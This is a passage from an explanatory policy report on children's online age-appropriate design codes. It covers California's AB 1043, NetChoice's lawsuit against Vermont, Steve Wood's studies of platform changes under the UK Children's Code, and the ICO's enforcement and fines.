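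The version of the replacement law that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June 2026 required a business either to estimate ages under AB 1043 or to give everyone the children's protections. The business could not use personal information collected for age estimation for any other purpose, or keep it longer than necessary. The 2022 Act contained similar limits.

This answers some of the privacy objection, because a developer would receive an age bracket instead of a passport or a face scan, and users could state their age once instead of in every app. But the system depends on people telling the truth, and it may not help much with websites that people open in a browser.

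EFF opposes AB 1043 even though the law does not explicitly require anyone to verify ages. EFF expects some developers to block minors rather than risk liability under laws such as the design code, although minors have a constitutional right to use most apps. It also points out that families share devices, especially in poorer households, and that small and open-source developers will struggle to comply. The law's definitions could cover almost any device that runs software, so people may have to give their age to more companies.

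AB 1043 also weakens the argument that companies can avoid learning anyone's age. A developer can still give all users the children's protections, but it must request the age signal anyway. Almost everyone with a phone or computer has to state an age under this system, though they do not have to prove it.

### The Vermont lawsuit

NetChoice's suit against Vermont in November 2026 repeated many of these arguments. The state's law calls for "proportionate" age assurance. According to Sugue, NetChoice says the rules do not clearly define this and offer no safe harbour, meaning a method companies could use without fear of penalties. It argues that cautious companies will collect sensitive information from all Vermont users, because they must separate adults from minors before they can apply the rest of the law.

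The attorney general published rules in October, which NetChoice describes as final. They may still have been changing, since CCIA commented on "revised rules" on 19 November and asked for more time to comply (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply with Vermont Age-Appropriate Design*). A clear list of acceptable methods would answer much of the complaint about the word "proportionate", though probably not the complaint about privacy.

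NetChoice also argues, more unusually, that Vermont's law limits the use of data too strictly. It says the law bars websites from using information about a minor to tailor their services, which could stop them from identifying underage users and removing their accounts. If a court reads the law that way, companies could not rely on what they already know about a user and might have to ask for documents or a face scan instead. But the claim also suggests that some of NetChoice's members can already identify children from existing data, which supports California's argument that estimating age does not always require collecting more data.

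EPIC, which supports the Vermont law, responded that the suit depends on arguments the Supreme Court and other federal courts have repeatedly rejected. The record on age estimation is more mixed, since the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice's case unproven and sent it back for more evidence. Vermont is in a different federal circuit, so its courts can consider the California ruling but do not have to follow it.

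## What have the codes changed in practice?

Nearly all the evidence on how design codes work comes from Britain, where the UK Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021, including to many of the companies the American codes cover. There is little American evidence because courts blocked the California Act before it took effect and kept much of it blocked until the state replaced it, and the other state codes are recent.

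### What companies announced

The most detailed count of changes is Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). Wood was a deputy commissioner at the ICO until 2022 and oversaw the code's development. He searched company websites and press coverage for changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017 to protect children's privacy or safety. If a company announced several changes at once, he logged each one separately. He counted 128, with a peak of 42 in 2021, and sorted them by type:

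| Type of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by default | 63 | Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s |
| Tools that users or parents switch on | 37 | TikTok let users filter all comments |
| Information | 21 | TikTok wrote a simple summary of its privacy policy |
| Support | 7 | Facebook and Instagram prompted children to report accounts they had blocked |

The timing suggests that the code had an effect. Only 12 of the 63 default protections came before 2021. Another 25 came that year, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn, around the September deadline. Several also matched the code's standards. Google switched off location history permanently for under-18s, and Meta stopped advertisers from targeting them by their interests.

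The companies rarely cited a law as the reason for their changes. Wood found only five announcements that named one, and none named the UK code. They were more open with legislators. In 2020 a TikTok executive told MPs that the code was already changing how the company operated, and in 2021 Google told Parliament that it had added protections for children to comply with it. TikTok also told US senators that it had voluntarily adopted much of the code in America. These statements are better evidence of the code's influence than the dates alone, although the companies had an interest in sounding cooperative, and some praised the code while arguing against parts of the Online Safety Bill. All four companies belonged to NetChoice, which sued in 2022 to stop California's version.

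Wood also wrote to 50 companies, including makers of games and AI systems, to ask what they had changed and why. Eight sent partial replies.

One of the clearest cases he describes is Poki, a free games website with more than 60 million users. 5Rights approached the company with evidence that it was tracking children by default and sharing their data. After eight months of discussion, Poki introduced high-privacy settings, stopped tracking precise locations and replaced profile-based advertising. It made these changes only in the UK, which is good evidence that the British code was the reason. It applied them to every UK user, so it did not have to find out which users were children.

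### The shift to parental controls

Wood's second study came out in May 2026 and covers 2024 to 2026. He looked at 70 platforms, including AI chatbots and games, and recorded 108 changes. According to the summary in the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), he again used company announcements and policies, but also considered research on whether the measures worked. Only five platforms answered his requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to respond.

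The two totals are not comparable, since the first covers four companies over about seven years and the second covers 70 platforms over about two. The mix of changes is more informative. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, the largest category shifted from default protections to tools such as parental controls. On the other platforms, default protections were still the most common type of change, and many of these were age checks.

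This matters because few families use parental controls. In his first study, Wood cited Snap's evidence to the US Senate that 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, were using its controls. A default setting protects a child even if the parents have never heard of it. Still, some of the shift may have a fairly innocent explanation. A company that made children's accounts private in 2021 cannot do so again in 2025, and a fall in new defaults does not mean that the old ones have gone.

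The second study also found little independently audited evidence that the tools companies had added worked or that people used them, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Platforms used 12 methods of age assurance between them, but 11 platforms still relied only on users stating their age. Compulsive use and harmful content remained common problems. AI companies were often setting their own standards for chatbots because the rules were unclear.

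Wood mainly recommended treating online services more like other products that can hurt children. Companies would have to test high-risk services for child safety before launch, with independent certification and audits. Ofcom would approve risk assessments for high-risk features, and the ICO would sign off impact assessments for new uses of children's data. Under the present code, companies mostly assess their own risks, and the regulator looks at the results later, if at all.

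### What the counts leave out

A count of announcements gives a pop-up reminder the same weight as a private account. It leaves out changes that companies never announced. Wood heard of some major ones, so he thinks he has understated the effect of regulation. But the count also includes protections that may not work, or that children avoid by giving an adult's date of birth.

It is also hard to tell which law caused a change. The four companies began to restrict targeted advertising to children in 2021, as the UK code took effect. By 2023, when the European Union's Digital Services Act was about to ban using profiles to target ads at children, they had stopped doing so. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, introduced high-privacy defaults for under-18s in 2022, the same year it agreed to pay $520 million over American allegations that included harmful default chat settings.

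The studies are not fully independent either. The centre that published them, Digital Futures for Children, is a joint project of the London School of Economics and 5Rights, and 5Rights funds it. Kidron co-wrote the foreword to the first study, and Wood assessed a code he had helped create. But two professors reviewed the first study, and the second contains much that is awkward for supporters of the codes.

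5Rights titled its own account of the second study *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, but acknowledged in the text that children's safety "has not yet significantly improved", which it blames on weak enforcement. A critic could just as easily blame the codes, and the studies cannot settle the matter because neither measured what happened to children.

In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, a commentary in *Internet Policy Review*, Posos Devrani (2026) accepts that regulation has made platforms change but argues that nobody knows whether children are safer as a result. Posos Devrani worries that companies put their effort into whatever is easiest to document, and is especially critical of a rule in the Online Safety Act that treats a company as meeting its duties if it follows Ofcom's codes. The UK Children's Code is a separate measure, but judging it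 by the number of announcements could encourage the same behaviour.

### Are children better off?

There is very little independent evidence of what the codes have changed in practice. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children*, a feasibility study for the British government, found a lack of high-quality causal evidence linking digital technology to children's mental health and wellbeing. Researchers will struggle to measure the effect of a privacy setting if they cannot yet measure the effect of social media.

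Researchers can test what platforms show children by creating accounts that pose as children. In 2023, Ofcom published an exploratory study using such accounts, which still encountered potentially harmful material. Repeating the same tests over several years would show whether platforms had improved, though not necessarily which law was responsible.

The ICO has evaluated its own work. It concluded in the ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) that many services had made changes because of the code but had more to do. In April 2024 it began a more intensive programme aimed at social media and video platforms. An internal review, the ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025), gives the results up to the end of May 2025:

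| Practice | Platforms the ICO engaged with | Platforms that made changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 |
| Location settings | 13 | 4 |
| Age assurance | 12 | 2 |

Some platforms did not need to change. Simple settings were much easier to fix than recommender systems, which choose what children see next and are central to the argument about harmful content. No platform had yet changed its recommender system. The ICO said its work on these systems had improved its understanding of the risks and led it to investigate TikTok.

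The review estimated that the changes had affected at least 747,000 children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group, counting a child as affected if they used a platform that had changed something. The ICO did not yet have evidence of how children had experienced the changes. By August 2026 it was reporting close to 5 million affected child users, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). That figure may include some children more than once, because the ICO's earlier totals for child users could count the same child on more than one platform.

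The ICO probably claims too much credit in places. The ICO's *Improving online privacy* describes X's decision to stop showing advertisements to under-18s as a "direct result" of the ICO's intervention, but X told the ICO's reviewers that it would have done this anyway. The video platform Dailymotion gave the ICO more credit, saying that without it the changes would have been different and taken longer. *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026) reports that the ICO plans to publish further findings this winter.

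### The regulator's record

Early critics said that 5Rights claimed credit for the code while the ICO had acted on none of its complaints, which was partly true. Wood confirms that 5Rights and other groups had submitted complaints, and that by May 2024 the ICO had taken no formal action under the code. It had written to 55 companies and carried out 11 audits. In 2023 it also fined TikTok £12.7 million for using the data of under-13s, and TikTok appealed. But that case relied on general data protection law, and the ICO's estimate of up to 1.4 million underage users was for 2020, before the code applied in full.

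5Rights, too, complained in *ICO research illustrates risk to children's data* that companies were still widely misusing children's data three years into the code. It called on the ICO to act more firmly.

The ICO has since become tougher. On 5 February 2026 it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for using children's data unlawfully. On 24 February the ICO (2026) fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit banned under-13s in its terms but did not check users' ages until July 2025. The ICO estimated that many under-13s were using the site and found that Reddit had no lawful basis for using their data. It also penalised Reddit for failing to assess the risks to children before January 2025, even though it allowed teenagers on the site. Both fines were for breaches of data protection law, not of the code itself.

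So the criticism that the ICO has not acted is now out of date, though this does not show that it acted on 5Rights' complaints. The ICO's statement about Reddit describes its own investigation and does not mention a complaint.

The ICO has had more difficulty with TikTok's recommender system. It opened an investigation in February 2025 into how the system uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds, and ordered TikTok to hand over information. TikTok appealed, arguing that the order concerned data used for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. As of the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), published that December, TikTok did not have to provide anything until the appeal was over, so an argument related to free expression could delay the regulator even in Britain.

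MLex reported that by August 2026 Snapchat had promised stricter age assurance, and both Snapchat and Instagram had improved their location features. The ICO was still considering action against six other high-risk services.

### How the critics' predictions compare

A few services have excluded children or left the UK. The ICO reviewed 32 social media and video platforms and questioned some about their settings. Of those questioned, BeFriend and Flickr changed their terms to admit only adults, and Frog decided to leave the UK. Imgur was also unavailable there by December 2025, three months after the ICO said it intended to fine Imgur's owner, MediaLab.

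The ICO's reviewers did not regard the departures as a bad outcome, because the platforms that left had raised concerns, and said they could not tell how far the ICO had caused them. But adults also lose access when a site leaves, which is one of the effects free expression groups worry about. Most of the platforms stayed open to teenagers, so the prediction was right about only a minority of them.

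A different law is set to exclude many more children. In 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. The UK Children's Code, which was written to let children use such services with better protection, does not require this ban.

Companies restricted some of the lawful material that children could see. Google put age limits on certain content about eating disorders in 2023, and YouTube reduced repeated recommendations of videos that idealise particular body weights. Wood links most changes to recommendations to the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act, because the UK code deals with data, not content as such. He also warns that filters can hide educational or supportive material about subjects such as self-harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so the censorship prediction remains largely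 untested. The studies did not examine news sites either, so it is unclear whether the publishers who objected in 2019 were right to fear age checks in front of their journalism.

Age checks spread mostly after the Online Safety Act's child protection duties took effect in July 2025. Between 2017 and early 2024, Wood found only four announcements about age assurance from the four largest companies. By 2026, 46 of the 70 platforms in his second study had at least one age assurance method, and many named the Online Safety Act as the reason, according to Posos Devrani. Facial age estimation was the most common method. In a survey covered by Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*, 53% of children said a platform had asked them to verify their age within a two-month period.

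The checks have not kept younger children out. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 still used at least one of five leading services with a minimum age of 13, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026).

The UK code itself led to few age checks in its first years, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' prediction. But the ICO is now pushing for more. It has been monitoring 17 platforms that appeared to rely mainly on users stating their age, and its chief executive said in March 2026 that there was "no excuse" for lacking effective checks, according to BusinessCloud.

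Companies can still give everyone the children's protections instead, as Poki did. But the ICO says a service with a minimum age must enforce it with robust checks. Many social networks ban under-13s, so even with better privacy settings, they would have to check ages or open their services to younger children.

The ICO asked six organisations how they used profiling to work out users' ages, and found that only two used it to remove under-13s. Both analysed the text users posted and sent suspicious accounts to human reviewers. The ICO concluded that profiling could support a robust age check but not replace one. This weakens California's argument that companies can estimate ages without collecting new data, at least for services that have to keep younger children out.
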